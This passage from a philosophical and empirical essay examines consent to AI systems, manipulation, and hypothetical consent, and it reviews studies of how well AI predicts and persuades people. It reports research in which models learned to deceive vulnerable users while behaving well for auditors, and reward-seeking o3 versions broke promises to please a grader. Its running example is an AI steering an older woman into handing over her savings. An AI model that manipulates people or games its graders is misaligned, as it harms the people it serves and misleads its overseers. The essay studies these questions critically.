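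Enoch argues that a preference lacks autonomy to the extent that injustice toward the person shaped it. The more serious the injustice and the larger its part in producing the preference, the less autonomous the preference is. If the grapes in Aesop's fable had belonged to the fox and Aesop had taken them away, the fox's new indifference to grapes would lack autonomy. The injustice also has to cause the preference in the right way. Enoch imagines being kidnapped and held for years in a room that happens to contain a piano. His resulting love of the piano could still be autonomous, although he admits that he can't say exactly what distinguishes such cases. He also allows that people can make a preference their own later, perhaps by understanding where it came from and endorsing it anyway.

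Consent gets its force largely from autonomy, so it loses force when it rests on an unjustly shaped preference. When the woman agrees to go hungry, her choice lacks nonalienation, the term introduced earlier, because she isn't living by commitments that are fully hers. Respect for those commitments therefore gives nobody a reason to defer to her agreement.

Enoch calls this a dangerous conclusion and qualifies it heavily. The deficit removes one objection to interfering with the woman, but it doesn't give a reason to interfere. Other objections remain. Interference often fails or does damage, and outsiders find it hard to tell an adaptive preference from a sensible choice among bad options. The woman also still has sovereignty because she made the decision herself, and overriding that decision would take the last word away from her. Enoch leaves for later work how much sovereignty should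 count in such cases.

Overriding Ruth's refusal is an attack on her sovereignty, even if the refusal has an unjust history. If she agrees, but an unjust history may have shaped her agreement, the system can usually decline without overruling her, because nobody is obliged to take over her savings.

### When the asker means well

Suppose the system really aims to give Ruth a comfortable old age, and spends a year getting her to enjoy leaving things to others. If it lies to her during that year, Enoch's argument still applies. He considers a case in which someone uses unjust means to change another person's preference for the better, and finds that the improved preference still lacks autonomy.

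If the system used only true remarks and small favours, it's harder to find an injustice. Enoch says it would be circular to count the damage to Ruth's autonomy as the injustice, since the injustice is supposed to explain that damage. A separate wrong would be enough, such as using her medical records without permission to find out when she was tired. Loosemore's idea that a system should ask before engineering anyone's choices might supply another. If Ruth has a right not to be steered without permission, steering her without it violates that right and weakens the yes that follows. But someone who thinks honest steering is harmless will deny that she has this right.

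So Enoch's account leaves open whether a yes given to an honest, benevolent asker is valid. He presents injustice as one of several sources of an autonomy deficit. Others include false beliefs and a conflict between what a person wants and what she wants to want.

The account is clearer when the system changes Ruth's options but not her preferences, as it did with the baffling bank website. Her yes isn't adaptive in Enoch's sense, because she may be choosing sensibly between letting the system take over and using the website. But Enoch points out that choosing the best of a bad set of options is not consent to having only those options. Ruth's permission for the system to run her accounts therefore doesn't excuse it for making them so hard for her to run herself.

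### Minds made to agree

An asker with more power over minds could get a yes without having to find the right words. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) raise this problem for cases where an AI is the one being asked. They hold that an AI capable of informed consent should not be made to work without it. But for two reasons, they don't think informed consent reliably protects AIs, even ones as intelligent as an adult human.

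*Engineered consent* occurs when someone has built or altered a mind so that it will agree to some work. Such a mind could pass any test of competence, information or freedom from threats, because it understands the work and really wants to do it. But its yes mostly reflects what its designer wanted, and the designer may profit from the work.

The other reason is copying, which can produce the same result without anyone altering a mind. Suppose only one AI in 10,000 would accept some miserable job. An employer who needs a million workers can run a million copies of that one. Every copy sincerely agrees, and the other 9,999 AIs' refusals don't reduce the number of workers the employer gets. Bostrom and Shulman expect demand for unusually compliant minds to create an enormous exploited underclass in this way.

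They have no general objection to giving AIs particular motives, and they even want AIs designed to be likely to approve of having been created. But they back up the consent requirement with a separate test of how well the mind's life goes, and say people should avoid creating a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve.

Enoch's account has trouble with minds built to be compliant. For a yes to be invalid, it requires an injustice toward the person whose preference is in question, and such a mind had no earlier life in which anyone could have wronged it. One would have to argue that building it to be compliant was itself the injustice.

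Bostrom and Shulman expect human minds to become easier to change too. Powerful AIs might be able to persuade people easily, and new neurological technology might allow fairly precise control of human motivation. They see benefits, such as help with breaking an addiction. But a person might agree to a change without foreseeing its drawbacks, and then not want to reverse it because of the motives it gave them.

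Unlike a newly built AI, Ruth had preferences before anyone altered her, so a rule could require her consent before the alteration as well as afterwards. Her later agreements would then depend heavily on that first yes. If the system got it with a well-chosen script, a long series of sincere and well-informed agreements could rest on a doubtful one. Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting an earlier saved version of a digital mind observe the effects of a change and veto it, but nobody can save a copy of Ruth. They also suggest stricter standards for informed consent, bans on some kinds of mental modification, and "guardian AIs" that stand between people and extremely persuasive systems.

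Copying also has a rough human counterpart. An asker that can choose among millions of people can approach only the compliant ones, and if it needs only a certain number of agreements, it doesn't have to change anyone's mind.

### Does the line depend on choices having no cause?

These arguments assume that advising people differs from manipulating them. Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, suspects that no definition can capture the difference well enough to build into a powerful AI.

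Byrnes begins with the ordinary view of choice, in which a decision starts in the person who makes it and has no earlier cause. If Bob lies to someone about what a button does and she presses it, people trace the press back to Bob's will and regard her as his instrument. When someone acts on good advice, they trace the action back to that person, not the adviser. Byrnes thinks this view is scientifically wrong, because even people's deepest desires are products of their biology and surroundings.

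The mistake does little harm when people know each other only roughly. A human adviser can't see most of what leads to Ruth's answer, so it seems to come from her. A system that understands her very well can trace her answer back to a bad night's sleep, a letter from the bank and something her sister said, and can influence some of those causes. Byrnes argues that for such a system, it becomes less and less coherent to ask whether an action was really Ruth's or the system's.

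Byrnes adds that people choose between "influence" and "manipulation" partly by whether they like what happened. For example, few readers would have wanted the self-help classic *How to Win Friends and Influence People* if its title had said "Manipulate" instead. He expects an AI with a desire not to manipulate anyone to choose its words the same way, and to think of its own conduct as helpful counsel. If he is right, a consent rule that bans manipulation but lets the AI seeking consent decide what counts as manipulation will restrain that AI very little.

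Several commenters replied that manipulation can be defined without assuming that choices are uncaused. One described a speaker whose falsehoods or partial truths predictably give a listener incorrect beliefs and so lead her to serve the speaker's interests. Another defended *compatibilism*, the view that a choice can be free even though it has causes. Even if Ruth's wishes are brain mechanisms, acting on them still differs from acting against them for somebody else's benefit. Prediction alone doesn't remove that difference. An old friend may know that Ruth will order the fish, but Ruth still decides to order it.

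This seems a good answer to the claim about causes. But Byrnes also argues that people's goals are partly unsettled, and compatibilism doesn't answer that. Suppose Ruth has never considered whether she cares more about independence or about ease. An adviser who brings up either one helps to form her view, and she had no earlier preference that the adviser could respect or violate.

Other replies accepted that the line is blurred and proposed leaving it to human judgment. An obedient AI could tell Ruth about anything it was doing that she might consider manipulative, and she could tell it to stop. A critic answered that a system with its own goal might find methods she wouldn't object to at the time, even though she would be appalled if someone described the whole process to her today. Another commenter thought consent could turn manipulation into guidance, as in therapy or coaching. Someone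 replied that plenty of people agree to these and later feel manipulated.

### Standards that allow for causes

A workable standard would have to refer to things that exist even if every choice has causes, such as beliefs, values and effects. Max Harms, an AI safety researcher whose work Byrnes discusses, separates people's basic values from their plans. An AI that tells him the store is closed changes his plan. One that tells him intense stories about the suffering of pigs may change how much he cares about pigs, which he doesn't want. His stopgap is to penalise an AI for moving people's values away from what they would have been if it had done nothing. He admits that this would discourage harmless conversations about philosophy. Another commenter would allow such changes if the AI asked for and got explicit permission, and would probably agree to be changed to enjoy salads more than burgers.

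Abram Demski, also an AI safety researcher, prefers to ask whether a change of mind is *legitimate*. Roughly, it is legitimate if the person would trust, before the change, the opinions she will hold after it, much as a chess novice would trust a grandmaster's moves over her own. Many people refuse heroin even though they expect they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't regard that change as legitimate. Demski says that what makes a change legitimate is still a big question, and he expects a complicated answer.

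Another proposal is to ask whether the outcome depends on the person. The commenter who made it imagines an AI that wants a future full of pink ponies and adapts its arguments to each listener, so that everyone ends up wanting them. The AI has to know a great deal about each listener, but an observer can predict the result without knowing anything about them. After honest counsel, people with different values would tend to reach different conclusions. They may sometimes agree for good reasons, so the test has to be what this listener would have concluded if they had wanted something else.

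Tarsney's standard was written for AI systems and is the most precise. It compares Ruth's choice with the one she would endorse under "semi-ideal conditions", where she has been given all the relevant information available to humanity and enough time to think. He doesn't assume that she reasons well. A statement is manipulative if it tends to move her away from the choice she would endorse. In the simplest case, Ruth would have kept her accounts without the statement, hands them over because of it, and would consider that worse under semi-ideal conditions.

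The speaker's intentions don't matter, because a harmful statement does the same damage whatever the motive. It also doesn't matter whether the choice is objectively good for Ruth, because Tarsney doesn't want AI companies or regulators deciding what is good for people. An AI therefore may not exaggerate the benefits of exercise to get her to the gym if she would rather stay at home once she knew the facts. In principle, researchers could test a system by comparing what people choose unprompted, what they choose after hearing from it, and what they endorse after studying the evidence at length. Tarsney estimates that this would take thousands of hours of work per model, and proposes training other AI systems to spot misleading statements and add the missing context.

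The table applies these standards to Ruth. In the first two cases, she hears the five chosen facts. In the third, the system steers her to the baffling bank and later asks, with full disclosure, to take over.

| Standard | Fully informed, she would refuse | Fully informed, she would agree | Baffling bank, then an honest request |
|---|---|---|---|
| No false beliefs that serve the asker | Forbids the script if the omission misleads her | Forbids the script if the omission misleads her | Allows the request |
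| No change to basic values (Harms) | Allows the script | Allows the script | Allows the request |
| Only legitimate changes of mind (Demski) | Forbids the script if she would distrust a search for winning words | Forbids the script if she would distrust a search for winning words | Forbids the steering if she would distrust it |
| Outcome depends on the person | Forbids the script if it was chosen to work whatever she wanted | Forbids the script if it was chosen to work whatever she wanted | Forbids the plan if it aimed at a takeover whatever she wanted |
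| Tarsney | Forbids the script | Allows the script | Forbids recommending the bank if she would regret switching, but allows the request |

Harms's distinction protects Ruth from a system that would make her love being dependent, but it doesn't protect her savings, because handing them over is only a change of plan. Tarsney's standard does protect her savings from a bad arrangement. It has a gap in the third case, though, because it tests each statement against what she would endorse in her actual circumstances, and by the time of the request she already finds the bank baffling. The months of free help that left her out of practice may not have involved any statements to test.

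The standards differ more deeply on the second case. A system that followed Tarsney's rule could work out what a well-informed Ruth would endorse, then pick whichever true facts would get her to agree to it. The commenter who proposed the pink-pony test places this somewhere between counsel and manipulation. The outcome depends on Ruth's values, but only as the system estimated them before the conversation. If the estimate is right, her finances end up as she would want them, which is nonalienation. But she has the last word only formally, because the system had already decided on the answer and chose its words to get it from her.

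## How well current AI systems predict and shape answers

To obtain Ruth's savings, the system had to be able to predict how she would answer and find words that would change her answer. Researchers have measured both abilities in current AI systems, mostly with survey questions, political opinions and small donations. None of these experiments had an AI seek consent to anything drastic, and an ethics board would probably not approve one that did.

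### Predicting one person's answers

The most encouraging results for would-be predictors come from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024, since revised using a 2026 model). An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. The participants also filled in surveys and played games for real money, and two weeks later they answered the test questions again. The researchers gave each person's interview and survey answers to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and told it to answer other questions as that person would.

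On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the simulation predicted the person's answer correctly 72.8 percent of the time. When the model had only demographic facts such as age, race and party, its accuracy was 60.4 percent. Always guessing the most popular answer would have been right 59.3 percent of the time.

The participants matched their own earlier answers only 79.5 percent of the time. Researchers often divide a simulation's accuracy by this kind of figure, which here gives 92 percent (72.8 ÷ 79.5). The 92 percent is easy to mistake for raw accuracy, but the simulation got 27 answers in 100 wrong. Guessing the most popular answer for everybody scores 75 percent on the same adjusted scale.

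A system can also predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them. Suppose Ruth would say yes to a question on a random 80 percent of days and no on the rest. Two of her answers would match 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a system that always predicted yes would be right 80 percent of the time, for a scaled accuracy of 118 percent. The consistency figure also matters for consent, because about a fifth of the answers changed within two weeks although nobody was trying to change them. Some of that change was probably carelessness, but an asker that can choose when to ask would have some real variation to exploit.

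Peng, Gui and colleagues got much weaker results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025). They built "digital twins", simulations of particular people, from each person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then ran 19 new studies on the people and their twins, measuring 164 outcomes, from attitudes toward hiring algorithms to willingness to share misinformation. The twins were about 75 percent accurate on a measure that gives partial credit for near misses, but random answers scored 63 percent, and twins built from demographic facts alone did as well as the full ones. The average correlation between people and their twins was only 0.20, so a twin poorly predicted whether the person it simulated would score higher or lower than other people.

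The two projects used different models, questions and measures, so the gap between their results is hard to interpret. One likely reason for it is that the General Social Survey covers the kind of attitudes that come up in a long interview about someone's life, while Peng and colleagues chose unfamiliar material. An AI proposing a new arrangement to Ruth would also be asking about something unfamiliar. It would have far more information about her than a two-hour interviewer could get, but this may help less than one would expect. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80 percent of each interview, accuracy on the survey questions fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent.

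Their simulations were least accurate for decisions with money at stake. In five economic games, which involved decisions such as how much to share with a stranger, the simulations predicted no better than assuming that every player would make the average choice. Interview and survey data didn't help. The simulated players were too rational, making choices closer to the most profitable ones than real players did. Deciding whether to hand over one's savings is presumably more like playing these games than stating an opinion.

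To search through scripts, a system also has to predict how a person's answer depends on the wording. The closest test in these studies used five published experiments. The simulations were good at distinguishing large effects from small ones, but typically overestimated their size by a factor of about five. Those were average effects on groups, so the studies don't settle whether a model can do the harder task of predicting which wording will work on a given person.

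The evidence from these simulations suggests that a perfect predictor is still a long way off. Suppose a system classified scripts as accurately as the best of these simulations answered survey questions, correctly labeling 73 percent of the working scripts and 73 percent of the useless ones. If ten scripts in 1,000 would work on Ruth, a script it labeled as working would succeed 2.7 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for a script chosen at random.

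### Changing opinions in conversation

An asker doesn't need a good model of Ruth if the same approach works on most people. The strongest evidence that AI systems have such an approach comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI with skilled human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations. In most of them, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The table shows the average shift compared with a control group that chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

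| Persuader | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, were paid to research them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at each point in their own earlier conversations. The AI's average effect was larger than the estimated effect of any individual human.

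A shift of 13 points measures how far people moved, not how many switched sides. Someone who moves from 45 to 58 now supports the policy, while someone who moves from 10 to 23 still opposes it. Among participants who began as opponents, 48 percent ended up as supporters after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to humans, depending on the group.

People can change their opinion of a policy without giving anything up, so the researchers also tried asking for money. Participants had earned a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence. The donations were real but small, and people may give away a bonus they have just received more readily than their savings.

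Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran similar experiments around national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. An AI argued for one of the two leading candidates and shifted preferences by more than video advertisements usually do. According to Nature Asia (2025), the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. A system therefore probably does not need to hide its aim to be effective, although hidden-influence accounts of manipulation might suggest that it does.

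Knowing something that discredits the persuader may do more to help people resist. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), ChatGPT tried to talk people out of misconceptions about economics, and it was less persuasive when the researchers had led them to see it as politically biased. In this case the resistance protected false beliefs, because ChatGPT was arguing for the consensus among economists.

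### What makes an AI more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports the largest set of experiments on this question. Almost 77,000 UK adults discussed one of 707 political positions with one of 19 models. The researchers varied the models' training, their instructions and the information they were given about the person.

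The most effective of eight instructions told the model to supply facts and evidence, which raised the average shift from 8.3 points to 10.6. Some techniques from the psychology of persuasion, such as recasting an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Across the instructions, models were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims. The benefit of asking for facts may depend on the model, since *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that an instruction to use facts affected persuasion unevenly.

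The contest with the debaters supports the same conclusion. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to the length and speed of a human's messages, it made about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. So the AI seems to have won mostly by saying more in the time available, rather than through a deep understanding of the listener.

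The 2025 experiments also included a small version of the search through scripts. The researchers trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change the listener's opinion. At each turn, the AI drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change it most. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, this added 2.3 points to a baseline of 7.3 for models with openly available weights, but only 0.6 to a baseline of 9.8 for the leading commercial models. They suspect that the commercial models' drafts were too similar for the search to help much. A dozen drafts is a very small search, however, and all the drafts followed the same overall strategy.

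Ordinary training by developers made a bigger difference. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, about the same size but trained differently, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers estimate that ten times as much computing power would add only 1.6 points.

Models that knew a participant's background and initial opinion were only 0.4 points more persuasive than models that didn't, and no method of personalization added more than a point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that customized messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

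A smaller experiment seemed to show otherwise, but a later correction weakened that evidence. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), 900 people debated either another person or the AI model GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponents, the odds that they would agree with it more after the debate were 81 percent higher than for human persuaders. But that comparison mixes the effect of the information with the effect of the AI. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported a calculation error and withdrew their claim that GPT-4 did significantly better with the information than without it. The corrected estimate is 49 percent higher odds with the information, with a confidence interval from 3 percent lower to 128 percent higher, which is compatible with either no benefit or a large one.

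These results are somewhat reassuring for Ruth, whose system was supposed to exploit its knowledge of her. But the models in these experiments typically had only some demographic facts and a short statement of opinion to work with. An AI can also adapt to someone during a conversation without having any prior information about them. In the 2025 experiments, talking with an AI changed opinions 41 to 52 percent more than reading a 200-word message by the same model, and some of that difference may come from the AI replying to what the person said.

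Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. Overall, 81 percent of the AI's claims were rated accurate in fact-checking. But when the newer version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would produce a shift of 15.9 points, with about 30 percent of the claims inaccurate.

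The persuasion doesn't seem to have depended on false claims, though. When the researchers told one model to make up evidence, it was no more persuasive than before. In the 2026 contest, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same persuasive effect, and people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false. A ban on lying would still be worth having, but on this evidence it probably wouldn't make an asker much less persuasive if plenty of true claims were available.

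### How long the change lasts

One month after the first of the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained. In the 2026 follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to something too small to detect. In the charity experiment, the researchers offered people a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, and the earlier conversation made no detectable difference.

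Two studies with shorter follow-ups found no fading. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a trial with 400 people tested conversations meant to make them more willing to admit that they might be wrong. The effect was moderate, and it was just as large two weeks later. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that a chatbot's influence on moral judgments was, if anything, larger after two weeks. But that result was barely significant and came from only about 50 participants, so the apparent growth may well be noise. Two weeks is too short for either study to conflict with the decay that the larger experiments found over months.

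Fading matters less for consent than for elections, because an action can remain in effect after the person who permitted it has changed their mind. If Ruth signs on the evening of the conversation, the system keeps control of her savings even as her opinion of the arrangement returns to what it was before. This is an argument for delay, discussed in a later section, but over a third of GPT-4o's effect would have remained after a month. The experiments also measured how the effects of only one or two conversations with a stranger faded. A system that talks to Ruth every day could renew the effect whenever it began to fade.

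### Learning to seek approval

A system could become good at getting people to say yes without anyone telling it to persuade them. Developers train models partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries many responses and training makes the kinds that score well more common. If the score comes from users' approval, the model learns to give whatever responses win approval.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) describes an early experiment in which models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive simulated users for good ratings. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behave properly with everyone else. An auditor who tested a system like this on 30 randomly chosen users would have a 55 percent chance of including no vulnerable ones (0.98^30). Because the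 users were simulated, the experiment doesn't show how often real products have learned to do this.

Later work looks at models that pursue the approval of their *grader*, the automated process that scores their responses in training. Such a model is hard to spot because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, it behaves exactly like a model that is trying to do what they want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two kinds of model by changing what models believed about the grader.

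Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other on documents saying the reverse. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. In a late version, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing broke its promise 87 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the copy that believed it rewarded honesty. In an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. By the later stage, whether the model kept its promise depended mostly on what it believed the grader would reward.

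None of these versions was a finished product, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. The finding still poses a problem for consent requirements, because a grader can check for a token of consent far more easily than for valid consent. A model like the late version of o3 might seek valid consent where it expected the grader to notice the difference, and settle for the token elsewhere. Direct tests may not reveal this. In one transcript, a model chose what users wanted over what a grader wanted, but said it did so because graders would reward that choice.

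Real users also give good ratings to some conversations that may be bad for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025 for those that could lead people to false beliefs, to value judgments that weren't really their own, or to actions that didn't fit their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

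The users were usually willing. They asked the AI whether their partners were manipulative, or exactly what to write to them, and seemed to accept the answers with little change. Some later regretted it, and a recurring complaint about messages the AI had drafted was "it wasn't me". In the terms used earlier, these users had sovereignty, because they chose to send the messages, but not nonalienation.

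In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, probably because those signs often included regret. But ratings were still above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. People usually don't notice that a new belief is false, so they don't mark the AI down for it.

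Developers often use such ratings to train a *preference model*, which then scores a new model's responses. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. Picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 responses didn't make disempowering responses much more or less common.

The ratings are weak evidence about what people would want on reflection. They came from users who chose to give feedback, and they covered whole conversations, so nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more cautious reply. The researchers also acknowledge that users may have a lasting wish to defer to the AI. Someone in a crisis may have good reasons for wanting to be told what to do.

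### From signing a petition to a serious request

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to collecting tokens of consent. An AI talked to people in the UK for about seven minutes about a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to another website and enter their name and email address. In the second of two studies, the conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

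The versions of the AI that most increased support for a petition were not the ones that collected the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was close to zero in both studies. Of eight strategies, supplying facts about the issue changed opinions the most and raised signing the least, though still by 16.2 points. Asking for escalating commitments, which resembles leading Ruth to a large agreement through small ones, raised signing by 20.6 points. Combining all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

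An AI can greatly increase the number of signatures without changing people's views much. The signatures still have some value. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the petition, so the AI probably got many people to act on a view they already held. But if a consent requirement only counts signatures, no one can tell these people from those who signed because the AI was good at getting signatures.

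Signing a petition is also a very small commitment. Ruth might sign one after a pleasant chat with an AI and still refuse to give the same AI access to her bank account. People have more reason to be careful when a lot is at stake, and they may ask a relative or wait a day before deciding. No one can estimate from a 20-point rise in petition signing how many people would agree to hand over their savings, let alone to have their character altered. The likelihood of agreeing could be close to zero for most people and high for a few who are lonely or frightened, and an average would also hide that difference.

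The results don't set an upper limit for future systems either. Participants were paid for their attention, but the AI had only a few minutes with each of them and no control over their circumstances. It couldn't recommend a bank they would find confusing, or wait until they were having a bad week. The technology is also changing quickly. Hackenburg and colleagues note that early AI systems could not match professional debaters, but by 2026 AI was beating world champions who had spent hours practising against it.

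## Hypothetical consent: acting on what a person would say

If a system can predict Ruth's answer, asking her may seem pointless. People already act on predicted answers when they can't get real ones, as in the two cases from Enoch described earlier, where a doctor gives blood to an unconscious patient and a bystander holds back a walker heading for an unsafe bridge. Enoch's third case is a citizen who has never consented to the state's authority and may be refusing to. Some philosophers think the state may govern him anyway because he would consent if he were rational.

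Each case imagines a different change in the person. The doctor imagines the patient awake, with the values she already has. The bystander imagines that the walker knows one more fact. The philosopher imagines that the citizen reasons better, which could change almost any of the citizen's opinions. The cases also differ in what the person has done, since the patient has said nothing but the walker is trying to get past the bystander.

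### Two objections

Consent is a normative power, so it has no effect until someone uses it. The best-known version of this objection comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who was criticising John Rawls's defence of principles of justice as the ones people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. In *The Original Position*, Dworkin accepts that if a group had agreed in advance how to settle its disputes, the agreement would be a powerful argument for settling them that way, but he doesn't see why an agreement that nobody made should be an argument too. Enoch adapts Dworkin's conclusion to say that hypothetical consent is "no consent at all" and helps as little as telling a thirsty person that there would have been water under other conditions.

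Fox (2014), in *Party to the Hypothetical Contract*, tries to show that hypothetical consent can bind people. If a principle follows from commitments central to who a person is, breaking it damages her understanding of herself. But on this account, she imposes the penalty on herself. That may give Ruth a reason to live up to her principles, but it doesn't obviously permit anyone else to act on her behalf.

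The other objection is that hypothetical consent is idle. The unconscious patient would agree to the transfusion because she wants to live and cares about certain people and projects. Those already seem to be good reasons for giving her blood, whether or not anyone mentions consent. Similarly, if a rational citizen would accept the state because the alternative is violent chaos, then avoiding violent chaos seems to justify the state directly. Enoch sets this objection out as what he calls the Transitivity Argument:

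1. The action is permissible in virtue of the person's hypothetical consent.
2. The person would consent in virtue of certain underlying reasons.
3. The relation "in virtue of" is transitive, so if A holds in virtue of B, and B in virtue of C, then A holds in virtue of C.
4. Therefore, the action is permissible in virtue of the underlying reasons.
5. Therefore, hypothetical consent does no work in making the action permissible.

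Defenders of hypothetical consent believe premise 1, which is used against them in the argument. Premise 2 is hard to deny, because people choose a hypothetical condition, such as being awake or well informed, on the grounds that the person would then respond better to the relevant reasons. Premise 3 is open to the objection that "in virtue of" means different things in the first two premises. For example, a patient might agree to a transfusion only out of blind obedience to doctors, which would explain her agreement but wouldn't be a good reason for the transfusion. Enoch doesn't rely on this objection, because it fails in cases like the citizen's, where the underlying reasons are supposed to be good ones.

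The objections together form a dilemma. If consent matters because it involves the person's will, a yes she never gave doesn't involve her will. If consent matters as a sign that there are good reasons for the action, those reasons are enough to justify the action without her consent.

### Enoch's answer

Enoch accepts the argument through step 4 but denies that step 5 follows. He compares hypothetical consent to solubility. A substance dissolves in water because of its physical structure, but several different structures could make it soluble. If any of them would have produced the same biological effect, the substance's solubility explains the effect better than its particular structure does.

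Similarly, the unconscious patient might agree because she fears death, because she loves life or because she wants to finish a philosophy paper. If the doctor may go ahead whatever her reason, the fact that she would agree is part of what justifies the treatment. The reply is weaker in the citizen's case because, on most views of rationality, asking what he would accept if he were rational already means asking what good reasons there are.

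Enoch also describes a second unconscious patient, a Christian Scientist whose religious commitments forbid transfusions. The two patients have equally strong reasons to go on living, and neither has consented or refused. Giving blood to the second still seems worse, and the natural explanation is that she would have said no.

Enoch answers the objection about unused powers by asking why actual consent matters. Hypothetical water is useless because people want water to relieve thirst, and hypothetical water can't do that. Likewise, hypothetical consent can replace actual consent only where it serves the same purpose. One purpose of actual consent is nonalienation, which Enoch thinks hypothetical consent can sometimes serve.

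Enoch reaches this view by comparing the Christian Scientist with a patient who refuses transfusions because he is afraid of needles. Both would refuse if they were conscious, so asking what they would say doesn't distinguish them. Asking what they would say if they were rational doesn't either, because Enoch stipulates that both would then drop their objections. He still thinks a doctor may treat the frightened man once he is unconscious, but that treating the Christian Scientist remains troubling.

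The two refusals differ in how closely each person identifies with the reason for refusing. The man may regard his fear as something that happens to him and wish he could get rid of it. The Christian Scientist wants to have her commitment and to act on it, and it is part of how she thinks of herself. A transfusion would therefore be an attack on her self in a way it wouldn't be for him. On this account, the hypothetical conditions that matter are those that bring out the commitments a person identifies with and filter out the ones she is alienated from.

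This invites the idle-consent objection again, since the deep commitments may now seem to be all that matters. Enoch answers with the case of a weak-willed believer who is as committed to Christian Science as anyone, but who would give in and ask for blood if he were awake and facing death. His deep commitments count against the transfusion, but his hypothetical consent counts in favour. Enoch isn't sure what the doctor should do, but he thinks the case differs from both a firm believer's and a non-believer's, so both considerations must matter. This support is fairly thin, because it depends on an intuition about a case he admits is unclear. He also says he wouldn't much mind if the deep commitments turned out to be decisive, since defenders of hypothetical consent would still get most of what they want.

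None of this gives a person sovereignty, meaning the last word on a decision. In Enoch's example, his daughter sometimes keeps the salt from him at dinner because she worries about his health. His deep commitments are not at stake, but how much salt he eats is his decision, so if he insists and she still refuses, she violates his autonomy. She can't justify this by saying that he would have decided otherwise under different conditions.

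For some decisions, sovereignty matters so much that hypothetical consent is no substitute for actual consent. Enoch thinks no way of finishing the sentence "she said no, but she would have agreed if" could make sex permissible. He likewise thinks a ruler who gave people no say would still be a dictator, even if the ruler's policies matched everyone's deep commitments. Of the three opening cases, he therefore accepts hypothetical consent in the patient's but rejects it in the citizen's.

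The walker's case is harder to classify, because the bystander overrides a decision the walker is actually making. In Enoch's version, the two share no language, and an interpreter will take time to arrive. This seems to matter a great deal, because the bystander relies on a prediction only until someone can explain the danger. Holding the walker would be much harder to defend after he understood the danger and still wanted to cross.

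### A consent rule with nobody to ask

A rule that accepts hypothetical consent has this form:

*The asker may do action a to person p if p would answer yes under conditions C.*

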